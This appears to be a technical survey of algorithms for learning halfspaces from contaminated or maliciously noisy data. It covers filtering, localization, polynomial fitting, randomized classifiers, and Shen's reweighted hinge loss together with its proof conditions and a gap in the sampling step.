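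Shen's paper on the reweighted hinge loss reports no experiments. Its theorem covers noise rates up to 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion, so it does not allow for even one corrupted example in data sets of the sizes used here. The algorithm may tolerate far more noise than the theorem guarantees, but only experiments could show that. Shen also suggests deleting examples with a filter and then minimising the ordinary hinge loss, but leaves this variant for others to investigate. Li's *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) analyses how much noise the method can tolerate and also reports no experiments.

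## Learning under bounded contamination without a margin, 2018 to 2026

Gaussian data have no margin, because some clean points lie arbitrarily close to every hyperplane. Awasthi, Balcan and Long's localized algorithm handles such data, but only under malicious noise and for halfspaces through the origin. Appending a constant feature does not extend it to other halfspaces, since the extended data no longer have the same variance in every direction. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) removed both restrictions for Gaussian data, with an algorithm that tolerates bounded contamination at a rate of order ε.

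### Filtering and localization for Gaussian data

The algorithm estimates the average label and the average of yx, together called the Chow parameters. On Gaussian data these averages determine the halfspace, because the average of yx has the direction of w* and the average label gives the threshold. To protect the estimates, the algorithm filters the data using the known Gaussian tails. When the average of (v·x)² is too large in some direction v, the filter finds a distance T along v beyond which the number of points exceeds four times the Gaussian tail bound plus a small margin for chance. It deletes every point beyond T, and at least two thirds of the deleted points are corrupted.

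The filter stops when the average of (v·x)² exceeds 1 by at most order η log(1/η) in every direction v. Klivans, Long and Servedio's deletion algorithm used a looser rule and had error of order √(η ln m). As with other filters for Gaussian data, the surviving corrupted points can still shift the average of yx by order η√log(1/η), and the error of the halfspace is of the same order.

Localization then removes the logarithm. For a halfspace through the origin, let h be the current guess for its direction. The algorithm keeps each point with probability exp(−(1/σ² − 1)(h·x)²/2), so the clean data that remain are still Gaussian but have standard deviation σ along h. This step is a kind of weighting in which each weight is randomly rounded to 0 or 1, but the weight depends on the point's distance from the current hyperplane, not on evidence that the point is contaminated.

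Clean points survive with probability σ, while the adversary can arrange for all its points to survive, so the corrupted share rises from η to about η/σ. Stretching the data along h back to variance 1 multiplies any small angle between h and w* by 1/σ. The filter estimates this larger angle with an error of order (η/σ)√log(σ/η). The error in the original angle is σ times this, or of order η√log(σ/η), so σ remains only inside the logarithm. For η = 0.01%, the square root is about 3.0 without localization and 2.1 with σ = 0.01. Repeating the step with smaller σ brings the error down to order η.

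For log-concave data whose means and covariances the algorithm knows, the same approach without localization gives an error of order √η at noise rate η, because small errors in the Chow parameters can then lead to larger errors in the halfspace. On the hypercube, where every feature is +1 or −1, the error bound is 2^(−Ω(∛log(1/η))). If the hidden constant is 1, this bound exceeds 10% even when η is one in a million.

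### Filtering, then fitting a polynomial

The constant in "order η" matters when η is 5% or 10%. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) fitted a polynomial instead of a halfspace and reached error 2η + ε, which is optimal for classifiers that give each point a fixed label.

Fitting polynomials was already the standard method for label noise. The method finds the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ with the smallest average of |y − p(x)|, then predicts with the sign of p(x) + τ, where τ is the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. It works if some low-degree polynomial p* is close to the true classifier on clean data. On Gaussian data, the best straight-line approximation to the sign of t is about 0.8t, with a mean squared error of 0.36, and the best cubic reduces this to 0.26. The error continues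 to fall slowly as the degree increases.

When the adversary can also move points, a single one can ruin the fit. At t = 1,000, the polynomial 0.8t has the value 800, so one corrupted example there adds as much to the total loss of p* as 800 or more clean examples. The algorithm therefore filters the data first. It needs a reference sample of clean, unlabelled points from the known distribution, and a number R that sets how selective the filter is. In outline, the filter works as follows:

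1. Collect all polynomials up to a given degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is at most ε/(2R) and whose average square is bounded.
2. Delete every point at which one of these polynomials exceeds a large fixed bound B in absolute value.
3. Among the same polynomials, find the p with the largest sum over the remaining points. If the sum is at most ε times the sample size, stop.
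4. Otherwise find the smallest threshold at which the share of data points with |p(x)| above it is at least R times the share of reference points, plus an allowance of ε/(2B). Delete the data points above the threshold and return to step 3.

Step 4 always finds a threshold. If the share of the data beyond every threshold were below R times the reference share plus the allowance, then adding up over all thresholds from 0 to B would bound the average of |p| by R · ε/(2R) + B · ε/(2B) = ε, and the filter would have stopped in step 3. The ratio in step 4 also limits how many clean points are deleted. If 1% of the reference points lie beyond the threshold and R is 2, the filter deletes only when at least 2% of the data do. Clean points beyond the threshold can make up about 1% of the data, so at most about half of the deletions are clean.

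The polynomial that matters for classification is p*² − 1. Because p* approximates the true classifier, which takes only the values +1 and −1, p*² is close to 1 on clean data, and p*² − 1 has a small average absolute value there. The filter keeps the sum of every such polynomial small over the remaining points, so the sum of p*² − 1 is small even though the algorithm never learns p*. As a result, |p*| averages at most about 1 over the surviving corrupted points, unless there are too few of them to matter.

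### Why the error is 2η

Suppose the sample has 1,000 examples and η = 5%. The adversary replaces 50 clean examples with corrupted ones. If the filter with R = 2 then deletes 30 of the corrupted examples, it also deletes at most about 30 clean ones.

The 20 surviving planted examples each contribute at most about 2 to the total absolute loss of p*, 1 from the label and 1 from |p*|. The fitted polynomial's total loss is no larger than that of p*, so it is at most about 40. A threshold drawn at random between −1 and 1 mislabels an example with probability at most half its absolute loss, so it makes at most about 20 mistakes on average. The final threshold is the best one, so it also makes at most about 20 mistakes, all of which may fall on clean examples.

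On the original clean sample, the classifier may therefore be wrong on 20 surviving examples, the 30 that the filter deleted and the 50 that the adversary removed, which is 100 out of 1,000, or 2η. This total does not depend on how many planted examples the filter catches, because a planted example that survives can cause one mistake, and for each one it deletes, the filter can also delete a clean example that the classifier may then get wrong.

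The filter deletes whole points, but fractional weights would give the same bound if the clean points lost no more total weight than the corrupted ones and the weighted sums of the polynomials stayed small. Fractional weights would not improve the bound, because half of the 2η comes from clean examples that the algorithm never sees.

The drawback is the running time. For an excess error of ε, the proof needs a polynomial with a mean squared error of order ε⁴, and for an intersection of k halfspaces the time is d to the power of about log(k)/ε⁸. For two halfspaces, and hence also for one, the exponent is around 100 million at ε = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but nobody could run the algorithm at that degree. Beyond Gaussians, the guarantee also holds for log-concave distributions, the hypercube and any other distribution on which large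 values of low-degree polynomials are rare enough, as long as the algorithm can draw clean unlabelled points.

### When most of the data are corrupted

Klivans and colleagues also consider an adversary who only adds examples, making the full data set up to Q times as large as the clean one. For Q = 10, nine in ten examples may be corrupted. If R = 2, up to half of the points the filter deletes may be clean, so it could then delete every clean point.

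They therefore set R = 2Q/ε. With 1,000 clean examples, 9,000 added ones and ε = 10%, R is 200. Even if the filter deleted nearly everything, only about one in 200 deletions could be clean. That is 50 points, or 5% of the clean data, apart from a small initial loss. However, a larger R weakens the condition on the surviving points, because the filter then controls only polynomials with a smaller average on the clean data. The proof then needs two polynomials, one above and one below the true classifier everywhere, that are close to each other on average. This is a stronger requirement than one good approximation. For one halfspace, the running time is d to the power of about Q²/ε⁴.

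The error bound is the number of mistakes the best halfspace makes on the whole data set, divided by the number of clean examples, plus ε. If the best halfspace makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are clean, the bound is 10% plus ε. The adversary can choose which halfspace fits best. If it labels all 9,000 added examples by a false halfspace that mislabels 300 of the clean ones, that halfspace makes only 300 mistakes in total, and the bound is 30% plus ε. For every nontrivial class of classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an error below half the bound, because the learner cannot tell which examples are clean.

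### Halfspaces on the hypercube

Localization relies on clean points near the true hyperplane, but on the hypercube there may be none. For example, the majority of the first three features is a halfspace with direction (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√3, so w*·x takes only the values ±0.58 and ±1.73, and no point lies closer than 0.58 to the hyperplane. For other halfspaces, a large share of the points lies exactly on a nearby hyperplane.

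For this reason, algorithms that are polynomial in both d and 1/ε were available for Gaussian and log-concave data but not for the hypercube, even under label noise. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, found one in November 2025. The fastest earlier algorithm with a comparable error took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. The new one works in three phases:

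1. **Influential features.** It computes the average of y·x_i for each feature i and picks the k features with the largest absolute averages. Each product is +1 or −1, so corrupting a share η of the examples moves an average by at most 2η. No example can be an outlier here, and the algorithm does not need to treat any.
2. **Halfspaces with a few heavy coefficients.** It learns the coefficients of the heaviest features from a sample much smaller than 1/η, which very probably contains no corrupted example. The remaining coefficients are all of comparable size, so their combined contribution is nearly Gaussian. The algorithm learns them by deleting outliers and then minimising a rescaled hinge loss.
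3. **Halfspaces that depend on few features.** It looks for a halfspace on the k chosen features alone that fits a small sample perfectly, using linear programming.

The algorithm runs both the second and the third phase and keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes on further examples. One of the two phases always succeeds, because every halfspace on the hypercube is close to one of the two types. Small samples play the same role as the small batches of Kearns and Li, but the number of features in them depends only on ε, not on d.

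The guaranteed error is a constant power of η, plus ε. For label noise, the proof gives an exponent of 1/25. If the constants were 1, an error of 10% would require a noise rate of at most 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that the exponent can probably be improved. The theorem shows that learning in polynomial time is possible, but its current bound guarantees almost nothing at realistic noise rates.

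### What randomized classifiers change

The limit of 2η for fixed classifiers and the limit for malicious noise come from the same construction, in which two halfspaces disagree only on one point u. Under contamination, each replacement removes a correct copy of u and adds a false one, so the adversary can balance the labels even if u has a probability of 2η, compared with η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. At η = 5%, it relabels 50 of the roughly 100 copies of u in a sample of 1,000, and a fixed classifier has an error of 10% when one of the two halfspaces is the true one.

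A classifier that tosses a coin at u has an error of 5% in both cases. Blanc showed in April 2026 that a learner that knows the distribution of the points can always achieve an error of η + ε under bounded contamination. Without that knowledge, the optimal error is 3η/2. Under malicious noise, the optimal error is η/(2(1 − η)).

This example shows where the extra η/2 comes from. A sample of 1,000 examples contains 50 copies of u labeled +1, 50 copies of u labeled −1, and 900 other points that each appear once with label +1. Suppose that u is in fact positive and that one of the 900 points, z, is negative and originally made up about 5% of the data. The adversary replaced all copies of z, almost all of them with false copies of u. A learner that does not know the distribution cannot distinguish z from the other 899 points, and predicting −1 on all 900 would be far worse. So it is wrong on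 z, which adds 5% to its error, and wrong half the time on u, which adds another 2.5%. Each replacement causes one mistake by removing a copy of z and half a mistake by adding a false copy of u. A learner that knows the distribution can detect that the sample has too few copies of z and toss a coin there too, which reduces the total error to 5%.

For each candidate halfspace c, Blanc's method for known distributions estimates the fraction of examples the adversary must have corrupted if c were the truth, without trying to decide which examples are bad. It counts both the examples that disagree with c and the surplus points in regions that hold more data than they should. If a region should hold 10% of the data but holds 13%, and a further 2% of the sample lies elsewhere and disagrees with c, the adversary must have corrupted at least 5%. The learner then looks for one randomized classifier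 whose error against every candidate c is at most the estimate for c. The true halfspace is among the candidates and its estimate is at most about η, so the classifier's error against it is also at most about η.

In the two-halfspace example, suppose the adversary leaves 80 positive and 20 negative copies of u. If u is positive, the adversary corrupted 2% of the sample, and if u is negative, 8%. Predicting +1 with probability 80% gives an error equal to the corruption rate in both cases. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a classifier exists for all candidates at once.

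The algorithm for malicious noise, which also achieves 3η/2 under contamination, does weight examples. It builds a mixture of classifiers by repeatedly adding the one that agrees best with the weighted data. An example has weight 1 if the current mixture labels it correctly and up to 3 if the mixture labels it wrongly. As in boosting, the examples that look wrong get more weight, and the cap of 3 keeps the corrupted ones from dominating. Blanc also proved that no single algorithm is optimal under both malicious noise and label noise.

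Gaussian data have no points with positive probability, so the 2η limit does not apply to them. For example, when η is 5%, two halfspaces that disagree on 10% of Gaussian data are 18 degrees apart, and the halfspace midway between them has an error of 5% against each. An error of η is still unavoidable, because if the adversary corrupts half of the labels where the two halfspaces disagree, any classifier has an average error of at least η against the two.

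### Reaching η efficiently

Blanc's algorithm for known distributions searches through mixtures of majority votes, which takes far too long. In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues replaced the search with online optimization, in which an algorithm makes decisions one at a time and learns the reward of each option only after deciding.

In each round t, the algorithm takes the majority vote h_t of a mixture of candidate halfspaces. It scores every candidate c by the error of h_t against c, minus the estimated share of corruption that c would imply. A high score means h_t is too inaccurate if c is the truth, so the next mixture gives such candidates more weight. This works because the average score of the candidates in the current mixture never exceeds ε, by a lemma of Blanc's, and a standard online algorithm guarantees that no candidate's total score over T rounds is much higher than the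 mixtures' total. The difference, called the regret, grows more slowly than T.

The second fact holds for the true halfspace, although the algorithm never identifies it. Its average score is therefore at most ε plus a regret term that vanishes as T grows. Its estimated corruption is at most η plus order ε, so the average error of h_1, …, h_T is at most η plus order ε. The final classifier uses one of h_1, …, h_T, picked at random, for each prediction.

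To run this on halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues replace the candidates with low-degree polynomials, which gradient steps can update efficiently. The polynomials again make the algorithm vulnerable to outliers. The algorithm filters in every round, using a test that depends on h_t, because filtering only at the start isn't enough for the sharper bound. The filter is called "weighted" because its test multiplies the polynomials by a factor between −1 and 1 for each example, but it still deletes points. Across all rounds, it deletes no more clean points than corrupted ones, apart from a small initial loss. An earlier version of the proof needed polynomials above and below the true classifier. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the argument that removed this requirement.

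For one halfspace on Gaussian data or the hypercube, the running time is d to the power of about 1/ε². At ε = 10% the exponent is around 100 instead of 100 million, which is still impractical. A much smaller exponent is unlikely with an error this close to optimal. Under label noise on the hypercube, with error measured against the corrupted labels, a much smaller exponent would give a faster algorithm for learning parities from noisy data, a well-studied problem with no known fast algorithm.

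| Method | Clean data | What happens to the points | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017 | Gaussian | deletes, and resamples near the hyperplane | order η | polynomial in d and 1/η |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2025 | Gaussian, hypercube and others | deletes once, then fits | 2η + ε | d^(1/ε⁸) |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025 | hypercube | relies on small clean samples, deletes for one step | power of η, plus ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
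| Blanc, 2026 | any, known | neither deletes nor weights | η + ε | exhaustive search |
| Blanc, 2026 | any, unknown | weights between 1 and 3 | 3η/2 + ε | polynomial, if finding the best-fitting halfspace were easy |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2026 | Gaussian, hypercube and others | deletes in every round | η + ε | d^(1/ε²) |

The two running times with exponents are for learning one halfspace on Gaussian data or the hypercube, and they omit constant and logarithmic factors. None of the algorithms in the table suppresses suspicious examples by giving them small weights.

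### Is contamination harder than malicious noise?

With unlimited computing time, an error of order η is achievable under both malicious noise and contamination. For efficient algorithms that must work for every distribution, the conversion by Blanc and colleagues turns the optimal malicious-noise error, ε = η/(2(1 − η)), into ε(1 − η) + η = 3η/2 under contamination. This is optimal for unknown distributions, so the conversion cannot be improved in general.

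Raising the learner's probability of success was harder than expected. The usual way is to train it several times and keep the classifier that does best on held-out data. Under contamination, the adversary sees all the data before corrupting it, so the training runs are not independent of one another or of the held-out data. Blanc and colleagues had to prove by a different method that the probability of success can still be raised.

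For a fixed distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise on their artificial classes exists because the algorithm for malicious noise can exploit contradictory pairs. If both (x, +1) and (x, −1) appear, the adversary must have supplied one of them, which gives the algorithm some information about how the adversary used its share of the examples.

Algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same x appears with both labels, lose at most a factor of two in the noise rate, and Blanc and colleagues proved that this factor is necessary. Averaging yx ignores such pairs because their terms cancel. The theorem does not apply to filters, because both copies of x add to the variance and can trigger a deletion. For halfspaces on Gaussian data, however, the gap is at most a constant factor, because efficient algorithms reach an error of order η under both kinds of noise.

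## The reweighted hinge loss and a constant noise rate, 2020 to 2025

If the clean data have a margin γ and form compact clusters, minimising the hinge loss once is enough to learn a good halfspace from contaminated data. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved this for the ordinary hinge loss, in which every example has weight 1. Under malicious noise, the method tolerates a noise rate of order γ. Shen (2025) added weights to the same argument and raised the tolerated rate to a constant.

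### Dense pancakes

Talwar assumes that every point, clean or corrupted, has length at most 1 and that the clean data have margin γ. The algorithm minimises the total hinge loss over all vectors w of length at most 1/γ. These include w*/γ, which has length exactly 1/γ and zero loss on every clean example.

A margin alone does not rule out the rare clumps of clean points that lead to Kearns and Li's limit, so Talwar excludes them with a condition on thin slabs of data. For a unit vector u and an example (x, y), the pancake of half-width τ consists of all examples (x′, y′) for which y′u·x′ differs from y u·x by at most τ. After each point is multiplied by its label, which reflects the negative examples through the origin, the pancake is a slab perpendicular to u. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The dense pancake condition with parameters τ, ρ and β requires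 that, for every unit vector u, at least a fraction 1 − β of the clean examples have a ρ-dense pancake.

Suppose the data have a million features and two equally large Gaussian clusters, a positive one centred at 0.1w* and a negative one at −0.1w*. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.001 in every direction, so the points have length about 1. Mirroring the negative cluster places it on top of the positive one. In any direction u, 99% of the points then lie within 0.0026 of the common centre, so a pancake of half-width 0.0052 around any of them contains 99% of the data. Here ρ is 99% and β is 1%.

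If a log-concave cluster has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in every direction, all but a fraction β of its points lie within (ln(1/β) + 1)/√d of its centre along u. If there are k equally large clusters in arbitrary positions, a typical pancake contains at least one whole cluster, so ρ is about 1/k. Shifting the data or appending a constant feature does not affect the condition, so the method also works for halfspaces that do not pass through the origin.

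### Why a dense pancake protects an example

The linear sum norm of a set of points is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding them with coefficients between −1 and 1. It limits how strongly the corrupted examples can pull on w. An example (x, y) pulls w in the direction yx with full force if y w·x < 1 and not at all if y w·x > 1, so the total pull of the corrupted examples is a sum of this kind.

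Let v be the minimiser, and suppose that it mislabels a clean example (x, y) whose pancake in the direction of v is ρ-dense, with τ at most γ/2. The sample has n examples, of which a share η is corrupted. Three groups of examples pull on v:

- **Clean examples in the pancake.** Since (x, y) is on the wrong side, these examples extend at most γ/2 in the right direction. The length of v is at most 1/γ, so y′v·x′ is at most 1/2 and each of them pulls with full force. By the margin, each pull has a component of at least γ along w*. There are at least ρ(1 − η)n of these examples.
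- **Other clean examples.** They may pull or not, but never away from w*.
- **Corrupted examples.** Their pull against w* is at most their linear sum norm.

If ρ(1 − η)γn exceeds the linear sum norm, the total pull has a positive component along w*. Moving v slightly toward w* would reduce the loss, which is impossible because v minimizes the loss. So v labels (x, y) correctly.

This argument assumes that v is free to move. If its length is exactly 1/γ, the total pull need not be zero at the minimum, but it must point straight outwards along v. Talwar therefore measures the pull along w′, the part of w* perpendicular to v, rescaled to length 1. There the total must be zero. Each example in the pancake contributes at least √(γ² − τ²), which is at least 0.87γ. Another clean example could pull against w′, but only if it extends more than γ in the direction of v. In that case y′v·x′ is more than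 1, so it does not pull at all. The corrupted examples again contribute at most their linear sum norm. The final condition is

ρ(1 − η) · √(γ² − τ²) · n > linear sum norm of the corrupted examples.

When it holds, every clean example with a dense pancake is on the correct side, and the clean error is at most β. The noise rate does not appear in β, so the error can be much smaller than the share of corrupted data.

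The proof uses only the slope of the loss at the minimum, where the loss itself may be large. It therefore also covers other losses, even non-convex ones, if their slope is bounded, steep enough when y w·x is at most 1/2, and zero when y w·x is at least 1. The proof needs the pancake condition only in the direction that the algorithm finally learns. Talwar points out that a user could check this on clean validation data.

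### Corrupted points in a line

Under malicious noise, ηn corrupted points of length at most 1 have a linear sum norm of at most ηn. The condition then allows a noise rate of order ργ. The same bound holds under bounded contamination, up to constants.

The adversary reaches this worst case by placing all its points in the same direction. In the example with a million features, it can put them all at w* with the label −1. At w = 0, each clean example pulls along w* with an average force of 0.1, and each corrupted one pulls the other way with a force of 1. If more than 9.1% of the examples are corrupted, the total pull points away from w*. The loss is convex, so its minimiser also points away from w* and mislabels more than half of the clean points. With a margin of 0.09, Talwar's condition guarantees an error of at most 1% up to a noise rate of 8.2%, which is close to the 9.1% at which the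 unweighted loss fails in this example.

The adversary is much weaker if it can only change labels. A mislabelled point from one of the clusters pulls against w* with a force of about 0.1, the same as a clean example, so the adversary would need to mislabel about half of the data. Talwar proves that, for a bounded number of log-concave clusters with centres at a distance of order γ, the hinge loss tolerates a constant rate of label noise when γ is at least a constant times log(1/β)/√d. Even the worst subset of clean points cannot line up in one direction, because the points typically extend only about 1/√d from their centres in any fixed direction.

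Planted points are more dangerous than mislabelled ones only because they can lie much farther out in a common direction, and a cap on the weighted variance limits this.

### Shen's algorithm

Shen presented a weighted version at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference in February 2025. It assumes that the clean data have margin γ and come from k equally large log-concave clusters. Each cluster centre has length at most r, and the variance of each cluster is at most 1/d in every direction. The algorithm also needs an upper bound η₀ on the noise rate. It works as follows:

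1. Draw n examples and delete every point longer than r + ln(9n/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure.
2. Set ξ = 2η₀ and σ̄² = 2(1/d + r²). Find weights q_i between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n and for which the average of q_i(w·x_i)² is at most σ̄² for every w of length 1.
3. Minimise the sum of q_i · max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i) over all w of length at most 1/γ, and output the direction of the minimiser.

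The second step is the weight program of Awasthi, Balcan and Long, but here it runs once and covers all directions instead of only those near the current guess. In the proof, Shen uses the weights to bound how much the corrupted examples can change the slope of the loss, whereas Awasthi and colleagues bounded the change in its value.

Ideally, the weights would make the linear sum norm of the corrupted points small, but it is unknown which points are corrupted. Minimising the linear sum norm of all the points avoids this problem, but no polynomial-time method for this is known. The weighted variance bounds the linear sum norm and is easy to compute.

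As in the localized algorithm, giving clean points weight 1 and corrupted points weight 0 satisfies the program with high probability. The expected average of (w·x)² over clean points is at most 1/d + r², and with on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors, the sample average is at most twice that in every direction. The first step very probably deletes no clean points. The error bound does not depend on that step, since the weights also limit the influence of very long points.

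In the example with a million features, suppose that 10% of the examples are corrupted and η₀ is also 10%. With r = 0.1, the cap σ̄² is about 0.02. The corrupted examples, which lie at w*, have (w*·x)² = 1, and the clean ones have about 0.01. By the same calculation as for the ten bad points on a line, the corrupted examples keep a total weight of at most about 0.012n and the clean ones at least about 0.788n. Averaged over the whole sample, the clean examples then pull along w* with a force of at least 0.079, against at most 0.012 from the corrupted ones. Without weights, the clean force was 0.09 and the corrupted force was 0.1, and the classifier failed.

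### The proof

Two bounds hold for any weights that satisfy the program. The first limits the corrupted examples. For any direction u of length 1 and any coefficients a_i between −1 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ a_i q_i (u·x_i) ≤ √(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ q_i² (u·x_i)²) ≤ √(ξn) · √(σ̄²n) = σ̄√ξ · n,

where all the sums run over the corrupted examples. The first factor is at most √(ξn) because there are at most ξn corrupted examples. The second uses q_i² ≤ q_i and the fact that the corrupted examples contribute no more to the weighted variance than all the examples together. So the weighted linear sum norm of the corrupted examples is at most σ̄√ξ · n.

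The second bound ensures that the program does not take too much weight from a dense pancake. The total weight is at least (1 − ξ)n. The corrupted examples hold at most ξn of it, and the clean examples outside the pancake hold at most (1 − ρ)n, since there are no more of them than that. At least

(1 − ξ)n − ξn − (1 − ρ)n = (ρ − 2ξ)n

remains for the clean examples in the pancake.

Talwar's argument now works with weights in place of counts. If v mislabels a clean example with a ρ-dense pancake, the clean examples in the pancake pull with a total force of at least 0.87γ(ρ − 2ξ)n along w* or w′, and the corrupted ones resist with at most σ̄√ξ · n. Shen rounds 0.87 down to 1/4, so the example is safe if

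(γ/4)(ρ − 2ξ) > σ̄√ξ.

The noise tolerance no longer depends on γ because σ̄ is also of order γ. The theorem requires r to be at most 2γ and 1/√d to be much smaller than γ, which makes σ̄ at most about 2.8γ. Dividing by γ leaves a condition on ρ and ξ alone. Since ξ appears under a square root, the tolerated rate is of order ρ².

The proof needs η₀ to be below ρ/4, and much lower still for the second condition. Shen suggests that a constant such as 1/4 would do in practice, but then ξ is 1/2, so the program may discard half of the total weight, possibly including whole clusters, and the bound (ρ − 2ξ)n is zero or negative.

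In an appendix, Li notes that removing clean examples can only lower the sum in the variance condition, and that each pancake loses at most a share η of the data. The method therefore also works under bounded contamination, with a somewhat smaller constant.

### The conditions of the theorem

Shen's main theorem guarantees a clean error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in polynomial time, if

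- the clean data have margin γ ≥ 16 ln(2/ε)/√d;
- they come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction;
- the cluster centres have length at most 2γ;
- the noise rate is at most 2⁻³², and ε is below 2/3;
- the sample has n = 2¹⁷ · d · ln⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples.

The constant comes from the condition above, which Shen simplifies to ρ ≥ 16(1/(γ√d) + r/γ + 1)√η₀. The proof uses pancakes of density 1/(4k), which is 1/256 for 64 clusters, and the bracket is at most 4. The inequality therefore holds whenever √η₀ ≤ 1/(256 × 64) = 2⁻¹⁴, which allows noise rates up to η₀ = 2⁻²⁸, sixteen times the rate in the theorem. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but also says that the approach cannot get close to a noise rate of 1/2.

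For d = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, the required margin is about 0.85. A cluster's standard deviation is at most 0.01 in every direction, so every clean point must be at least 85 standard deviations from the true hyperplane. The sample size is about 2.3 × 10¹⁴, which would take about nine exabytes to store at four bytes per number. At a noise rate of 2⁻³², about 54,000 of these examples would be corrupted on average.

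The margin has to grow as the target error falls because points in the tail of a cluster have sparse pancakes. Li objects to making the margin depend on the target error, since the user chooses ε but the data determine γ. For a fixed margin, the theorem cannot guarantee an error below 2exp(−γ√d/16), however large the sample. With 10,000 features and a margin of 0.5, that limit is about 8.8%. Shen believes that running the algorithm inside the localized rounds of Awasthi and colleagues would remove the logarithm from the margin condition.

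Gaussian clusters do not exactly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a few of their points can fall anywhere. A second theorem therefore replaces the margin assumption with the requirement that the cluster centres lie at least 64 ln²(d/(εδ))/√d from the true hyperplane. In the example, this minimum distance is 217, although a typical point lies only about 1 from its centre. The steps of the proof need a distance of only about 1.5, so the condition is much stronger than necessary.

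### When weights tolerate more than no weights

A constant tolerance is better than one of order γ once d is large enough, because the required margin shrinks as d grows. The constants determine how large d must be. For a fair comparison, suppose that the clean data satisfy the conditions of Shen's theorem with the smallest permitted margin, that ε is 1%, and that both methods first delete every point longer than 3. This removes practically no clean points when d is at least 10,000, because their typical length is then at most 2. Without weights, the corrupted examples can pull with a force of at most 3ηn, and Talwar's condition becomes 0.87ργ(1 − η) > 3η.

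The table compares this condition with several versions of the weighted one. The third and fourth rows use the exact constants from the proof (0.87 instead of 1/4, and the exact value of σ̄). The last row also assumes that the algorithm knows the corrupted share and the clean variance exactly, and that both cluster centres lie about 1.1γ from the origin.

| Constants | Noise rate with weights | Noise rate without weights, d = 10,000 | Weights tolerate more from about |
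|---|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters, as in the theorem | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% | d = 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 64 clusters, last inequality of the proof | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | d = 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 64 clusters, exact constants | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | d = 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 clusters, exact constants | 0.07% | 3% | d = 2 × 10⁷ |
| 2 clusters, known noise rate and variance | 7.5% | 11% | d = 20,000 |

At 10,000 features, the unweighted loss has the better guarantee in every row. The margin is 0.85, so a corrupted point of length 3 pulls only about 3.5 times as hard as a clean point at the margin, and there is little for reweighting to correct. At a million features, the margin is 0.085 and the corrupted point pulls about 35 times as hard.

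These are sufficient conditions, so either method may tolerate more corruption in practice. The threshold also depends on how long the corrupted points may be. If they could be ten times as long, the dimensions in the last column would fall by a factor of 100. Shen's cut-off is about 42 in the example with 10,000 features, so without a tighter cut-off the weights would be useful at much lower dimensions.

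### A gap in the sampling step

The weight program requires the corrupted share of the sample to be at most ξ = 2η₀. Shen uses a Chernoff bound to show that the probability of a larger share is at most exp(−η₀n/3). The corresponding lemma requires only 32 ln(1/δ) examples, or 147 for δ = 1%. That is enough for η₀ between 1/8 and 1/4, the range the lemma covers, but the main theorem applies the lemma with η₀ = 2⁻³², which is outside that range.

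At that rate the lemma would be false. In a sample of 430 million examples, the permitted number of corrupted examples, 2η₀n, would be 0.2, so a single one would violate the condition. The chance of at least one corrupted example would be about 10%, well above δ.

Li found this gap and repaired it by requiring n ≥ (3/η₀) ln(1/δ), which makes the Chernoff bound at most δ. Nothing else in the proof requires a large η₀. For η₀ = 2⁻³² and δ = 1%, the new requirement is about 59 billion examples. Li counts this as an increase in the constant of the sample size, but the theorem already requires 2.3 × 10¹⁴ examples when d is 10,000. With ε = δ = 1%, its stated sample size meets the new requirement for data with more than about 20 features, so the theorem holds and the repair increases the sample size only in very low dimensions.

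### Sparse halfspaces

Shen's sample size grows in proportion to d even if only a few features matter. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, adapted the algorithm to a w* with at most s nonzero coefficients. Their version makes three changes:

- It deletes points with an unusually large coordinate instead of points with a large length.
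- It caps the weighted variance only over nearly sparse directions, using the same semidefinite relaxation as Shen and Zhang's localized algorithm for sparse halfspaces.
- It minimises the weighted hinge loss over vectors of length at most 1 whose absolute coefficients add up to at most √s, and compares y w·x with γ instead of 1. Every vector of length 1 with s nonzero coefficients satisfies this second limit.

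The extra limit complicates the gradient argument. At a minimum v that touches both limits, the total pull need not point along v. It has the form λ₁z + λ₂v, where z contains the signs of the coefficients of v and λ₁ and λ₂ are unknown non-negative numbers. The perpendicular part of w* no longer works as a test direction, because the pull along it may not be zero. Zeng and Shen use w′ = w* − c·v instead and choose c so that the pull along w′ is exactly zero:

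c = (λ₁ z·w* + λ₂ v·w*) / (λ₁√s + λ₂).

Since z·w* ≤ √s and v·w* ≤ 1, c is at most 1. If the clean examples in the pancake outweigh the corrupted ones, c is also positive, and the rest of the argument holds. An example in the pancake of a mislabelled point has a component of at least γ along w* and at most γ/2 along v, so it pulls along w′ with a force proportional to at least γ/2. A clean example that would pull against w′ must extend more than γ along v, where the loss is flat. The algorithm does not require the values of λ₁, λ₂ or c.

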